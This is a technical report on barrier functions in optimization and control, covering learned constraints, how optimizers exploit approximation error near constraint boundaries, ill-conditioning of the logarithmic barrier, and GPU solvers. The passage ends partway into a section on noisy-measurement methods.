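# Learned barrier functions and approximation error near constraint boundaries

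## Barrier functions, constraint boundaries and what a guarantee means

A barrier function is a function that keeps an optimizer or a controlled system on the permitted side of a limit. The limit is a constraint c(x) ≥ 0, where x is either a decision, such as the pipe sizes in a water network, or the state of a machine, such as a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead. Points that satisfy the constraint are feasible, and those where c(x) = 0 form the constraint boundary. Optimization and control theory use different kinds of barrier function, but researchers in both fields traditionally wrote them from known formulas. They now often fit them to data instead, usually with a neural network. Fitted functions have errors, which matter most at the boundary, where a small error can make a forbidden point appear permitted.

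### The barrier in optimization

Constrained optimization looks for the smallest value of an objective f(x) among the feasible points. An interior-point method replaces this problem with a series of unconstrained ones by adding a term to f that keeps the search inside the feasible region. Forsgren, Gill and Wright (2002), in *Interior Methods for Nonlinear Optimization*, set out what such a term should do. It should depend only on the constraint functions, be as smooth as they are, and grow to infinity along any sequence of interior points that approaches the boundary. The usual choice is the logarithmic barrier, −μ ln c(x), which gives the barrier objective

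B(x, μ) = f(x) − μ ln c(x),

with one logarithm for each constraint if there are several. The positive number μ is the barrier parameter, the weight on the barrier term.

The simplest example is to minimize x subject to x ≥ 0. The solution, x = 0, lies on the boundary. A constraint that holds with equality at the solution is called active. The barrier objective is x − μ ln x. Its slope, 1 − μ/x, is negative for 0 < x < μ and positive for x > μ, so the minimum is at x = μ. A solver that lowers μ toward zero step by step therefore approaches the boundary without reaching it.

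For small μ, the barrier objective is almost the same as f except in a thin layer next to the boundary. At x = 100μ the barrier changes the slope of the objective by 1%, at x = μ it cancels the slope altogether, and at x = μ/10 the total slope is −9. This steepness makes the condition number (a measure of how strongly a calculation can amplify errors) grow, a problem that helped put researchers off barrier methods until interior-point methods revived in 1984.

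The barrier also depends on how one writes the constraint. The condition x³ ≥ 0 permits the same points as x ≥ 0, but its barrier term is −μ ln x³ = −3μ ln x, so the minimizer moves from μ to 3μ. A learned constraint could have the correct sign at every point and still shift the minimizer, because the solver uses the constraint's values and slopes as well as its sign.

### The barrier in control

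A controller has to respect a limit over time. Suppose a function h of the state is non-negative on a set of safe states and negative outside it. The set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves. If the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary, the set is forward invariant exactly when h is not decreasing at any boundary point. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces this basic result to the mathematician Nagumo in the 1940s. The state moves continuously, so it can leave the set only by passing through h = 0, where the condition ensures that h is not decreasing. Inside the set, h may rise or fall.

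In the 2000s this idea returned as the barrier certificate, whose inventors borrowed the name from optimization. A certificate is a function whose inequalities, if they hold everywhere required, prove that a given system never reaches an unsafe state. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) uses three inequalities. With the sign convention used here, h must be negative at every unsafe state, non-negative at every possible starting state, and increasing along the system's motion only on the boundary, where h = 0.

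A control barrier function extends the idea to systems with an input, such as a brake. At every state, some available input must keep h from falling faster than a permitted rate, and that rate shrinks to zero at the boundary. Engineers often use such a function to build a safety filter, which changes a proposed action as little as possible to satisfy the condition. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a car with adaptive cruise control. There, h is the distance to the car ahead minus 1.8 seconds times the following car's speed, so the boundary is a gap of exactly 1.8 seconds.

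In both optimization and control, whether a barrier works depends on its behavior at the boundary, but the two kinds of barrier behave very differently there. For the constraint x ≥ 0, the optimization barrier −μ ln x goes to infinity as x approaches 0 and is undefined for x < 0. The control barrier function h(x) = x is zero at x = 0 and negative for x < 0. It only has to satisfy its inequalities, and doesn't need to be large or steep at the boundary.

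*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) provides an exception to this distinction. It also defines a "reciprocal" barrier for control, modeled on the logarithmic one, which goes to infinity at the boundary. If a model error makes the reciprocal condition impossible to satisfy, the control input must grow without bound. As Xu and colleagues point out, a function that is zero at the boundary can become negative, so the state can cross while the input stays finite, and the controller can then bring it back. When they simulated the car on a road whose slope its controller did not know, the gap fell short of the required distance by at most 0.3525 meters, within the 0.3532 meters that their theory allowed.

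### What may be learned

Data can enter a barrier method at three places.

The constraint may be unknown. Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, consider a water network that must keep a minimum pressure at every junction. Checking whether a design meets this requirement requires a slow hydraulic simulation. An engineer can run the simulation on a sample of designs, fit a fast approximation to the results, and optimize with the approximation as the constraint. If the solver then applies a logarithmic barrier, it computes the logarithm exactly, but the barrier is in the wrong place wherever the approximation is wrong.

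Other work learns the barrier term itself. *Learning to optimize with hidden constraints* (Babier, Chan and colleagues, 2018) studies radiation therapy plans, which an oncologist accepts or rejects by criteria that nobody has written down as formulas. The paper trains a classifier on accepted and rejected plans and uses the logarithm of its output in place of ln c(x). An exact barrier would require that output to be zero at every infeasible plan. A trained classifier may not separate the plans perfectly, so the paper defines a weaker δ-barrier, which is a barrier for a somewhat larger set than the true feasible set. The δ-barrier therefore does not keep the optimizer out of the region between the true boundary and the edge of the larger set.

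The third possibility is to learn a safety certificate. The designer usually knows which states are forbidden, but not which of the remaining states the controller can keep safe. A car ten centimeters from a wall has not hit anything, but at high speed it cannot brake in time. A neural network can provide a function h that separates the states that can be kept safe from those that cannot. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) treats such a network as a candidate until its conditions have been checked at every required state. If an inequality fails in even one small region, the proof is void, even if the system never enters that region.

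### Average error and the layer at the boundary

Ordinary training reduces the average error over a sample of points, which can be low even when the error is large in small regions. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (*Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, 2022) trained a network on 1,000 evenly distributed samples of a smooth, wavy function of one variable. The network's average error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, nearly 70 times as much.

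More data may not close the gap. The same authors prove a lower bound on the number of samples any learning method needs to guarantee a small error at every input, when the target is known only to be a neural network of a given size. The bound holds however the sample points are chosen. For 15 input variables, seven layers and weights of at most 2, guaranteeing an error below 1/1024 would take more samples than there are atoms in the universe. By contrast, the number of samples needed for a small average (squared) error grows only polynomially with the number of input variables. The bound describes the worst case over a very broad class of targets, and prior knowledge can reduce the number of samples needed. For example, m samples exactly determine a polynomial in one variable of degree less than m. But a designer who uses a large network because the true constraint is unknown often has little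 such knowledge.

Suppose the limit is again x ≥ 0, but a learned barrier permits every x ≥ −0.002. It is wrong only in the layer between −0.002 and 0. This layer is 0.1% of the range from −1 to 1, so the barrier correctly classifies 99.9% of points sampled uniformly from that range. A test on 1,000 such random points will miss the layer completely about 37% of the time. Yet a solver that minimizes x subject to the learned limit returns the forbidden point x = −0.002 on every run.

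If the objective improves toward the limit, the best permitted point lies on the boundary of the set the learned constraint describes, and the solver can gain by going wherever that set extends past the true limit. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025), which develops a method for putting learned constraints into optimization problems, warns that small errors can be "systematically exploited during the optimization". A safety filter is similarly sensitive to errors near the boundary. It leaves the proposed action alone while the safety condition holds by a comfortable margin, so errors in h deep inside the safe set often have no effect. It intervenes when the state is approaching the boundary too fast, and its action then depends directly on h and its slope. For example, a driver who wants to go faster than the car ahead will keep the filter intervening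 for as long as that car is in the way.

Thind and colleagues measured the effect using learned constraints for a methane reactor, a chemical plant and a water network. After training each constraint, they added a margin to absorb error. They set the margin by split conformal prediction, making it large enough to cover the constraint's error at about 90% of held-out random points. The margin covered the error at 89% to 94% of new random points, as intended. But it barely reduced violations among the decisions the optimizer returned. The share that violated the true constraint fell from 48.8% to 48.5% for the reactor, from 36.6% to 35.2% for the plant and from 50.7% to 48.5% for the water network.

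Closeness to the boundary explains only part of the loss in coverage. In almost all of 30 runs on the reactor and the plant, the margin covered a smaller share of the returned decisions than of random points equally close to the boundary. The gap was 12 to 70 percentage points, and in the worst run the margin covered only 17% of the returned decisions. The optimizer also selects, among boundary points, those where the error favors its objective. Adding a penalty that pulled the solver back into the interior raised coverage to 100% in 28 of the 30 runs.

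### Three strengths of guarantee

Claims that a learned barrier is "safe" can mean quite different things. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, distinguish constraints that a system always satisfies, constraints that it satisfies with a stated probability, and constraints that its design merely encourages it to satisfy. The last are soft constraints, which penalize violations in the objective but do not rule them out. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that in convex problems, a sufficiently large penalty on the size of the violation still reproduces the hard-constrained solution whenever one exists. For example, when minimizing x subject to x ≥ 0, a penalty of w per unit of violation gives the right answer, x = 0, if w is greater than 1. If w is less than 1, the objective decreases without bound as x goes to minus infinity. The word "soft"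 therefore describes how a designer has written the constraint and leaves open how much is known about the result. It is more useful to classify that knowledge as a guarantee at every point, a guarantee with a stated probability, or good results on tests.

A guarantee at every point requires verification, a proof that covers a whole region. Samples alone are not enough because there are always points between them. Kranzlmüller and colleagues pass entire sets of states through the network and compute bounds on its output, so a training loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid. This guarantee still depends on an accurate model of the system. In the cruise-control example, the barrier function was exact and the proof was correct, but an unmodeled slope still pushed the car past the boundary.

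A guarantee with a stated probability is weaker, and its meaning depends on what is random. Split conformal prediction gives a guarantee about a random input, but the user of an optimizer needs one about the decision it returns. Thind and colleagues prove that the first does not imply the second. In their example, points (u, v) lie in a unit square. The true limit is u + v ≤ 1, the learned one is v ≤ 1, and a margin of 0.9 tightens the learned limit to v ≤ 0.1. The learned constraint's error at any point is u, so the margin covers exactly the 90% of the square where u ≤ 0.9. Suppose the solver maximizes objectives that all increase with v, and that some also increase with u while the rest decrease with u. It returns (1, 0.1) for those that increase with u, which violates the true limit, and (0, 0.1) for the rest, which satisfies it. The failure rate therefore equals the share of objectives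 that increase with u, which can be anywhere from 0 to 100%, while coverage stays at 90%.

*Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* offers a probability that the returned solution is feasible, but Thind and colleagues point out that its proof relies on an independence assumption. Given a point's true feasibility, the margin's success there must be independent of whether the learned constraint accepts the point. They instead calibrate on returned decisions. They solve 300 randomly drawn problems, check each answer with the simulator, and certify the margin only if at most 19 answers fail. With 95% confidence, every margin certified in their study has a failure rate of at most 12%. On fresh problems, the 22 certified margins they checked failed at most 5% of the time, and the eight rejected ones failed 13% to 20% of the time. The certificate covers only problems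 drawn from the same distribution and solved by the same solver.

Good test results are the weakest and most common of the three. They can bound the failure rate if the test points are drawn at random from the conditions of use. For example, 1,000 such points without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. If the points are drawn any other way, the bound applies only to the conditions tested. The learned limit x ≥ −0.002 misclassifies 0.1% of random points, so it would often pass a test on them, but its user relies on the points the solver returns, and it misclassifies all of those.

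## Ill-conditioning of the exact logarithmic barrier

The logarithmic barrier makes calculations near a constraint boundary look numerically dangerous even when every formula is exact. Solvers usually minimize the barrier objective with Newton's method. At each point, the method approximates the objective by a quadratic with the same slope and curvature, then steps to the quadratic's minimum. As μ falls, the curvature across the boundary grows without limit, while the curvature along it stays moderate.

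### The gradient and the Hessian

With several constraints cᵢ(x) ≥ 0, the barrier objective is B(x, μ) = f(x) − μ Σ ln cᵢ(x). The derivative of ln cᵢ is ∇cᵢ/cᵢ, so the gradient, or vector of slopes, is

∇B = ∇f − Σ (μ/cᵢ) ∇cᵢ.

Differentiating again gives the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes curvature:

∇²B = ∇²f − Σ (μ/cᵢ) ∇²cᵢ + Σ (μ/cᵢ²) ∇cᵢ∇cᵢᵀ.

At a minimizer of B the gradient is zero, so ∇f = Σ (μ/cᵢ) ∇cᵢ. As μ shrinks, each ratio μ/cᵢ normally approaches the constraint's Lagrange multiplier λᵢ, which measures how much the best objective value would improve if the constraint were slightly relaxed. For an active constraint with a positive multiplier, cᵢ is therefore close to μ/λᵢ. The coefficient μ/cᵢ in the Hessian stays near λᵢ, but the coefficient μ/cᵢ² is close to λᵢ²/μ, which goes to infinity. For an inactive constraint, cᵢ stays away from zero, so both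 coefficients go to zero with μ.

The matrix ∇cᵢ∇cᵢᵀ has curvature only in the direction of ∇cᵢ, perpendicular to the boundary, so the last sum adds very large curvature across the active boundaries and none along them.

A two-variable example shows the effect. Minimize x₁ + ½x₂² subject to x₁ ≥ 0. The solution is (0, 0), and

∇B = (1 − μ/x₁, x₂), ∇²B = diag(μ/x₁², 1),

where diag(a, b) is the matrix with a and b on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The barrier minimizer is (μ, 0), where the Hessian is diag(1/μ, 1). The eigenvalues of a Hessian are its curvatures along perpendicular directions, and here they are simply the diagonal entries. The condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, is 1/μ. For μ = 10⁻⁶ it is 10⁶, and the contours of B close to the minimizer are roughly ellipses a thousand times as long as they are wide.

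### The eigenvalue theorem

Forsgren and colleagues state the general result under three assumptions about the solution. The gradients of the active constraints must be linearly independent, every active constraint must have a positive multiplier (strict complementarity), and the Lagrangian f − Σ λᵢcᵢ must curve upward in every direction tangent to all the active boundaries.

Suppose a problem has n variables and m active constraints, where 1 ≤ m < n. When μ is small, at a strictly feasible point near the solution where the active constraints have values of order μ, the Hessian of B has m eigenvalues of order 1/μ and n − m eigenvalues of order 1, all positive. Its condition number is therefore of order 1/μ. The n − m smaller eigenvalues differ by only O(μ) from the curvatures of the Lagrangian along the active boundaries, so the Hessian still contains accurate information about the original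 problem.

The restriction on m matters because ill-conditioning comes from the spread of the eigenvalues, not their size. In the one-variable problem of minimizing x subject to x ≥ 0, the Hessian at the barrier minimizer is the single number 1/μ, so its condition number is 1 however small μ becomes.

The large eigenvalue also depends on strict complementarity. If the objective is ½x² and the constraint is again x ≥ 0, the objective has zero slope at the boundary, so the multiplier is zero and strict complementarity fails. The barrier minimizer is then x = √μ, where the second derivative of B is 1 + μ/x² = 2. The large eigenvalue is gone, but with μ = 10⁻⁶ the minimizer is 10⁻³ from the solution instead of 10⁻⁶.

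The theorem does not cover points much closer to the boundary than μ, where the condition number can be much larger. In the two-variable example with μ fixed at 10⁻⁶, moving from x₁ = μ to x₁ = μ/1000 raises the condition number from 10⁶ to 10¹², and it grows without limit as x₁ approaches zero. Forsgren and colleagues take this as support for the old practical rule of keeping the iterates (the successive points a solver visits) from getting too close to the boundary.

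### The decline and return of barrier methods

Barrier methods were popular in the 1960s, when Anthony Fiacco and Garth McCormick developed much of their theory. Late in that decade, Freerk Lootsma and Walter Murray independently showed that the Hessian becomes increasingly ill-conditioned as the barrier minimizers approach the solution, and singular in the limit. Murray published formulas for its eigenvalues and eigenvectors in *Analytical expressions for the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the Hessian matrices* (1971).

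The discovery came just as augmented Lagrangian methods and sequential quadratic programming were emerging as alternatives. Both seemed more efficient in practice, and neither suffered from unavoidable ill-conditioning. By the early 1980s, almost all researchers in mainstream optimization had given up on barrier methods.

In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar announced a polynomial-time method for linear programming that was reportedly 50 times faster than the dominant simplex method. A year later, other researchers showed that it was formally equivalent to a logarithmic barrier method. As interest in barrier methods revived, users repeatedly found that computed solutions were far more accurate than expected from the condition numbers.

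Margaret Wright showed in 1994 that the Hessian is ill-conditioned throughout a region around the solution, unless there are no active constraints or as many active constraints as variables. In a smaller region that includes the barrier minimizers, the ill-conditioning has a special structure tied to the gradients of the active constraints. In 1998 she analyzed how this structure affects rounding errors in a closely related system of equations, and found that the computed steps were more accurate than a naive analysis would predict.

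The survey *Conic Optimization Theory* (2017), however, attributes the decline of barrier methods to severe accuracy and robustness problems in finite-precision arithmetic, and warns that methods using only the original variables can still have these problems. Its warning concerns semidefinite programs, whose constraints require a matrix to have no negative eigenvalues. Wright's result concerns ordinary inequality constraints and holds under specific conditions, so both can be right. Forsgren and colleagues agree that the classical method is flawed, but blame the length of its steps instead of its arithmetic.

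### Why rounding errors usually do little harm

Newton's method computes its step p by solving ∇²B p = −∇B. Under a standard bound, a relative error in the data of this system can grow by a factor of up to the condition number of ∇²B. For the barrier, this bound appears to allow very large errors in the step.

Suppose μ = 10⁻⁸, so the condition number is about 10⁸. In double-precision arithmetic, the unit roundoff u, the largest relative error of a single operation, is about 10⁻¹⁶. Near the boundary of a constraint such as 1 − x₁² − x₂² ≥ 0, the terms on the left nearly cancel, so a value of 10⁻⁸ may be computed with an absolute error of 10⁻¹⁶, which is a relative error of 10⁻⁸. Multiplying this by the condition number gives a bound of about 1 on the relative error of the computed step, so the step could be completely wrong.

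The actual error is far smaller. In the two-variable example, write c for the computed value of the constraint function x₁. The first component of the Newton step is

p₁ = −(1 − μ/c) / (μ/c²) = c − c²/μ.

At x₁ = 1.5μ, the exact value of p₁ is −0.75μ. If c contains an error e, so that c = 1.5μ + e, then p₁ changes by −2e − e²/μ, or about −2e. With μ = 10⁻⁸ and e = 10⁻¹⁶, the error is 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ in a step of length 7.5 × 10⁻⁹. The second component, −x₂, doesn't change.

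The same thing happens in general, for three reasons.

1. An error in the value of cᵢ changes the coefficients μ/cᵢ and μ/cᵢ². These multiply ∇cᵢ in the gradient and ∇cᵢ∇cᵢᵀ in the Hessian. The largest errors therefore lie almost entirely in the span of the active constraint gradients, meaning the directions that one can build by combining those gradients.
2. In those directions, the Hessian's eigenvalues are of order 1/μ. Solving the system divides by them, which shrinks errors by a factor of order μ. An error of order u/μ in the gradient of B thus becomes an error of order u in the step. The Hessian's error is larger, of order u/μ², but it multiplies a step that is itself of order μ near the barrier minimizer, so it also contributes only order u.
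3. Along the boundary the eigenvalues are of order 1, so errors do not shrink, but they were small to begin with. Rounding in ∇f contributes order u. Factorizing the Hessian, the usual way to solve the system, adds an error of order u/μ in no particular direction. This again multiplies a step of order μ and contributes order u.

The total error in the step is therefore typically a modest multiple of u. Rewriting the equations as a larger, well-conditioned system is unlikely to give a more accurate step, because rounding errors of order u remain in the new system's data.

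This protection depends on several conditions:

- The solution satisfies the three assumptions of the eigenvalue theorem.
- The current point is close to the solution, and no active constraint has a value much smaller than μ.
- The barrier parameter μ is much larger than u. Otherwise the factorization may fail.
- The solver uses a direct method that is backward stable, which means that its computed answer exactly solves a slightly altered system.
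- The errors come from rounding. Errors in a learned constraint can be much larger and can point along the boundary, where the large eigenvalues do not shrink them.

Some of these conditions can be relaxed. Stephen Wright (2001), in *Effects of Finite-Precision Arithmetic on Interior-Point Methods for Nonlinear Programming*, replaced the requirement of linearly independent gradients with a weaker one. He gives the example of minimizing z₁ inside two circular disks of different sizes that touch at the solution, (0, 0). Both boundaries have the same tangent there, so the constraint gradients are parallel and many pairs of multipliers satisfy the optimality conditions. Rounding can then cause larger errors in the computed multipliers. For the primal-dual methods he analyzed, these errors do not affect performance until μ falls to about √u, or 10⁻⁸.

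The requirement of a direct method is harder to drop, because ill-conditioning can severely slow iterative methods, which approach the solution of a linear system through repeated matrix multiplications. Montoison, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *GPU Implementation of Second-Order Linear and Nonlinear Programming Solvers*, describe iterative methods as ineffective in most cases for the systems that arise in interior-point methods. Gould (1999), in *Iterative methods for ill-conditioned linear systems from optimization*, proposed first transforming the system to isolate the main cause of the ill-conditioning. The condition number also determines how many bits a computer needs to store the Hessians and their inverses, as *Interior Point Methods with a Gradient Oracle* (2023) points out.

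Ill-conditioning also affects ordinary gradient descent, which subtracts a fixed multiple t of the gradient at each step. Near the minimizer of the two-variable example, t must be less than 2μ, or the first coordinate oscillates with growing amplitude. But each step multiplies x₂ by only 1 − t. With μ = 10⁻⁶, reducing x₂ by a factor of ten takes more than a million steps, even in exact arithmetic, whereas Newton's method brings x₂ to zero in one step.

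### The poor Newton step after μ falls

The main defect of the classical barrier method appears just after the solver reduces μ, even in exact arithmetic.

Suppose the solver has reached the exact minimizer x₁ = μ in the two-variable example and then cuts the barrier parameter to μ′ = μ/10. The new minimizer is at μ/10, so the ideal step is −0.9μ. At the current point, the slope of the new barrier objective is 1 − μ′/μ = 0.9, and its curvature is μ′/μ² = 0.1/μ. The Newton step is the negative slope divided by the curvature, which is −9μ. This is ten times the ideal length and lands at x₁ = −8μ, outside the feasible region.

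The quadratic approximation in Newton's method fails because it has constant curvature. The curvature of the new barrier objective is 0.1/μ at x₁ = μ but 10/μ at the new minimizer, a hundred times as much.

The same thing happens with general constraints. Forsgren and colleagues show that if a solver starts at the old barrier minimizer and takes a full Newton step p, each active constraint satisfies approximately

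∇cᵢᵀp ≈ −cᵢ(μ/μ′ − 1).

A step p with ∇cᵢᵀp = −cᵢ would just reach the boundary of the linearized constraint. Halving μ produces such a step, and a larger cut is likely to produce an infeasible one. A tenfold cut, typical in practice, gives a step about nine times the distance to the boundary.

The example also shows that Newton's method converges only in a narrow region. Let r = 1 − x₁/μ′ be the relative distance from the new minimizer. Substituting the formula for the Newton step shows that each full step replaces r by r². The method therefore converges only if r is between −1 and 1, or equivalently if x₁ is between 0 and 2μ′. Starting at x₁ = 10μ′ gives r = −9, which becomes 81 after one step. The region of convergence shrinks in proportion to μ.

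A solver can shorten the step to stay feasible, commonly by going at most 99% of the way to the boundary. In the example, this puts the next point at x₁ = 0.01μ, or one tenth of μ′. The point is feasible but too close to the boundary, and the condition number there is a hundred times that at the new minimizer. The solver then needs six more Newton steps to come within 1% of the minimizer. These wasted steps recur every time μ falls, which is why Forsgren and colleagues consider classical barrier methods inefficient.

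### Primal-dual and modified barriers

Primal-dual methods fix the step by treating the multipliers as separate unknowns. In the classical method, the multiplier estimate is always μ/cᵢ. When the solver cuts μ by a factor of ten, every estimate also falls by a factor of ten, although the old estimates were probably close to correct. A primal-dual method keeps the old estimates and applies Newton's method to the equations

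∇f − Σ λᵢ∇cᵢ = 0 and cᵢλᵢ = μ′.

For x₁ in the two-variable example, these become 1 − λ = 0 and x₁λ = μ′. At the old minimizer, x₁ = μ and λ = 1, so the first equation holds and λ does not change. Linearizing the second equation then gives the step μ′ − μ = −0.9μ, which reaches the new minimizer exactly. In general, the primal-dual step follows the tangent to the curve of barrier minimizers as μ changes, so it usually approximates the next minimizer well.

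The improvement in the step does not come from better conditioning. Eliminating the multipliers from the equations leaves a smaller "condensed" system for x alone, whose matrix contains the coefficient λᵢ/cᵢ where the barrier Hessian has μ/cᵢ². These coefficients are equal at a barrier minimizer, so the condensed matrix is just as ill-conditioned there. If the active gradients are independent and strict complementarity holds, solvers can instead keep the multipliers and scale the larger system so that it stays well-conditioned.

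Modified barrier methods attack the ill-conditioning itself by keeping μ from going to zero. They use the function

M(x, λ) = f(x) − μ Σ λᵢ ln(1 + cᵢ(x)/μ).

In the two-variable example, the minimum of M is at x₁ = μ(λ − 1). With the correct multiplier, λ = 1, the minimizer is exactly x₁ = 0 for every positive μ. The solver can therefore use a moderate value such as μ = 0.1, for which the condition number at the solution is only 10. In practice the correct multiplier is unknown, so the solver has to improve its estimate in stages. If it starts with λ = 2, it finds x₁ = μ. Dividing λ by 1 + x₁/μ then gives the correct value in one update, though more complicated problems usually need several.

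This approach no longer guarantees a feasible minimizer, because the logarithm in M is defined wherever cᵢ is greater than −μ. In the example, an estimate of λ = 0.5 gives x₁ = −μ/2. Forsgren and colleagues warn that modified barriers may be inefficient for constraints that every iterate must satisfy.

### Ill-conditioned systems on GPUs

Tolerating harmless ill-conditioning has recently become useful for running optimization on graphics processors (GPUs). Conventional solvers usually work with a larger system than the condensed one because the larger system is better conditioned. Factorizing it accurately requires numerical pivoting, which reorders rows and columns during the factorization. Each reordering depends on earlier ones, so pivoting is hard to parallelize. The condensed matrix has a larger condition number, but with suitable adjustments it is positive definite, so a solver can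 use Cholesky factorization, which is stable without pivoting.

Pacaud, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Condensed-space methods for nonlinear programming on GPUs*, examined whether this trade-off is acceptable. They extended Margaret Wright's 1998 analysis of inequality constraints to problems that also have equality constraints. One of their two methods, HyKKT, adds a large multiple γ of a matrix built from the equality constraints' gradients. They show that the structure still limits the loss of accuracy, under conditions much like those listed above and with γ of order 1/μ. The other method, LiftedKKT, replaces each equality g(x) = 0 with the band −τ ≤ g(x) ≤ τ. This band is so narrow that ill-conditioning is severe from the start, so the solver has to correct each computed step by iterative refinement, which repeatedly solves for the remaining error.

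With these methods, GPUs solved large problems up to ten times as fast as conventional processors, but the gain depends on the accuracy required. Montoison and colleagues compared a GPU solver with the conventional solver Ipopt on the largest electricity-network problems. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the GPU solver took 3.7 seconds on average and Ipopt took 38.5. At 10⁻⁸, the times were 12.8 and 37.8 seconds, and the GPU solver solved ten of the problems while Ipopt solved eleven. The researchers warn that condensed systems can be ill-conditioned near the solution. This may explain part of the decline, but the cause can't be determined from their timings.

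Researchers are also applying this approach to model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly solves an optimization problem to plan its next actions. *GPU-Accelerated Direct Transcription-Based Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) lists both methods as options and derives the condensed system for LiftedKKT.

### How fast the Hessian changes

The condition number describes the curvature at one point, but guarantees about how many steps a solver needs also depend on how quickly the curvature changes between points. Many standard analyses assume that the Hessian is Lipschitz continuous, meaning its change between any two points is at most a constant L times the distance between them. Hamad and Hinder (2026), in *An adaptive interior-point method with backtracking line search for convex constrained optimization*, point out that the barrier Hessian has no such constant over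 the whole feasible region. For −μ ln x, the second derivative is μ/x² and its rate of change is −2μ/x³, which is unbounded near zero.

Considering only points where the barrier objective B is no higher than at the start barely helps, even though a solver that always reduces B never leaves this set, because the logarithm grows so slowly. Suppose a solver minimizes B(x) = x − μ ln x from x = 1, where B = 1. B is still about 1 at x = e^(−1/μ), which for μ = 0.01 is only about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ from the boundary. The constant L for this set is roughly 2μe^(3/μ), so it grows exponentially with 1/μ, and so can iteration bounds that depend on it.

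The classical theory of interior-point methods uses self-concordance instead of a Lipschitz constant. In one variable, self-concordance requires |f‴(x)| ≤ 2f″(x)^(3/2), and −ln x satisfies this with equality at every x > 0. Its curvature can change very fast near the boundary, but it changes little over a step that is short compared with the distance to the boundary. The logarithmic barrier for linear constraints is self-concordant, but the one for general nonlinear convex constraints may not be.

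Hamad and Hinder prove a bound for that more general case. Their method adds a positive number to the diagonal of the Hessian and then shortens the resulting step until the barrier objective falls enough. They assume that the original objective and constraints have Lipschitz continuous first and second derivatives and that the solver starts from a strictly feasible point. The method then brings the objective within ε of its minimum in at most order ε^(−2/3) iterations, up to logarithmic factors, so a thousandfold improvement in accuracy raises the bound about a hundredfold. The proof shows how long a step the method can accept at each iteration, so it does not need a Lipschitz constant for the barrier Hessian.

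## How estimation and learning errors grow near the boundary

Rounding errors rarely spoil a barrier solver's steps, partly because they are so small. A constraint fitted to data can have an error of 10⁻², compared with 10⁻¹⁶ for rounding, and the effect of that error depends on where it enters the barrier. A solver can use a smooth model of the constraint inside the logarithm, or a trained network that replaces the whole barrier term, logarithm included. Without a model, it can use noisy measurements of the constraint's value and gradient at each point. Calculations below without a citation were derived for this report.

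### A learned constraint inside an exact logarithm

Suppose a differentiable model ĉ replaces c, and the solver takes every value and derivative from ĉ. It then minimizes

B̂(x, μ) = f(x) − μ ln ĉ(x).

The derivatives are consistent with the values, so a good solver finds the minimizer of B̂ accurately, but B̂ is the barrier objective of a different problem.

In the running example, minimizing x subject to x ≥ 0, suppose the model is ĉ(x) = x + ε. The slope of B̂ is 1 − μ/(x + ε), so the minimizer is x = μ − ε. For ε = 0.01, the minimizer is 0.09 at μ = 0.1 and −0.009 at μ = 0.001. Lowering μ makes an exact barrier more accurate, but here it moves the minimizer past the true boundary once μ falls below ε. While μ is larger than ε, the barrier keeps the minimizer feasible despite the model error, so feasible early iterates are not evidence that the final answer will be feasible.

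With a Lagrange multiplier λ, the solver converges to a point where ĉ is about μ/λ. The true constraint value there is about μ/λ − ε, which becomes negative once μ falls below λε. A steeper objective has a larger λ, so the violation begins at a larger μ. For example, changing the objective from x to 10x raises that threshold from μ = 0.01 to μ = 0.1.

Two simple remedies are to stop lowering μ at λε or to subtract a margin m from ĉ. Subtracting the margin moves the minimizer to μ + m − ε, which is feasible for every μ if m ≥ ε. Both remedies need a bound on the model's error at the point the solver returns. Thind and colleagues found that a margin that covers the error at 90% of random points may cover it at far fewer of the returned points.

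An error in the model's gradient can instead shift the minimizer along the boundary. In the two-variable example, which minimizes x₁ + ½x₂² subject to x₁ ≥ 0, suppose the model is ĉ = x₁ + κx₂. It has the correct value at the solution (0, 0), but its boundary is slightly tilted. The minimizer of B̂ is x₂ = κ and x₁ = μ − κ². For κ = 0.1, the shift along the boundary is 0.1 for every μ, and the minimizer is infeasible once μ is below 0.01.

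A small error in value can also come with a large error in slope and curvature. For example, the learned constraint ĉ = x₁ + 0.001 sin(100x₂) is never wrong by more than 0.001, but its slope along the boundary is wrong by up to 0.1 and its curvature by up to 10. The true problem has one minimum, at x₂ = 0, while the learned problem has four local minima, at x₂ of about −0.097, −0.043, 0.014 and 0.071. None of them violates the true constraint by more than 0.001, but a solver can stop almost 0.1 away from the true minimum.

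Ill-conditioning remains numerically harmless near a minimizer of the learned problem that meets the assumptions of the eigenvalue theorem. The large eigenvalues then belong to the gradients of ĉ, and rounding errors shrink as they do in exact solvers. The model's own error is not amplified by 1/μ either. If an error e in the constraint value is much smaller than μ, it changes the Newton step at x₁ = 1.5μ by only about −2e. But the step's length is of order μ, so an error of 0.01 is much larger than the step long before μ reaches 10⁻⁶.

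The assumptions can also fail. In the sine example, the curvature of the Lagrangian along the boundary varies between −9 and 11, although its true value is 1 everywhere. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so it has no curvature between its kinks and no well-defined slope at them. Newton's quadratic approximation can therefore miss a sharp change nearby.

### Separate noisy measurements of values and gradients

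*Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2022) considers tasks such as tuning a machine without exceeding a temperature limit. The operator has no formula for the limit, only noisy measurements, and every setting tried must be safe. The paper's algorithm, LB-SGD, applies stochastic gradient descent to the logarithmic barrier, using noisy estimates of the gradient to choose each step.

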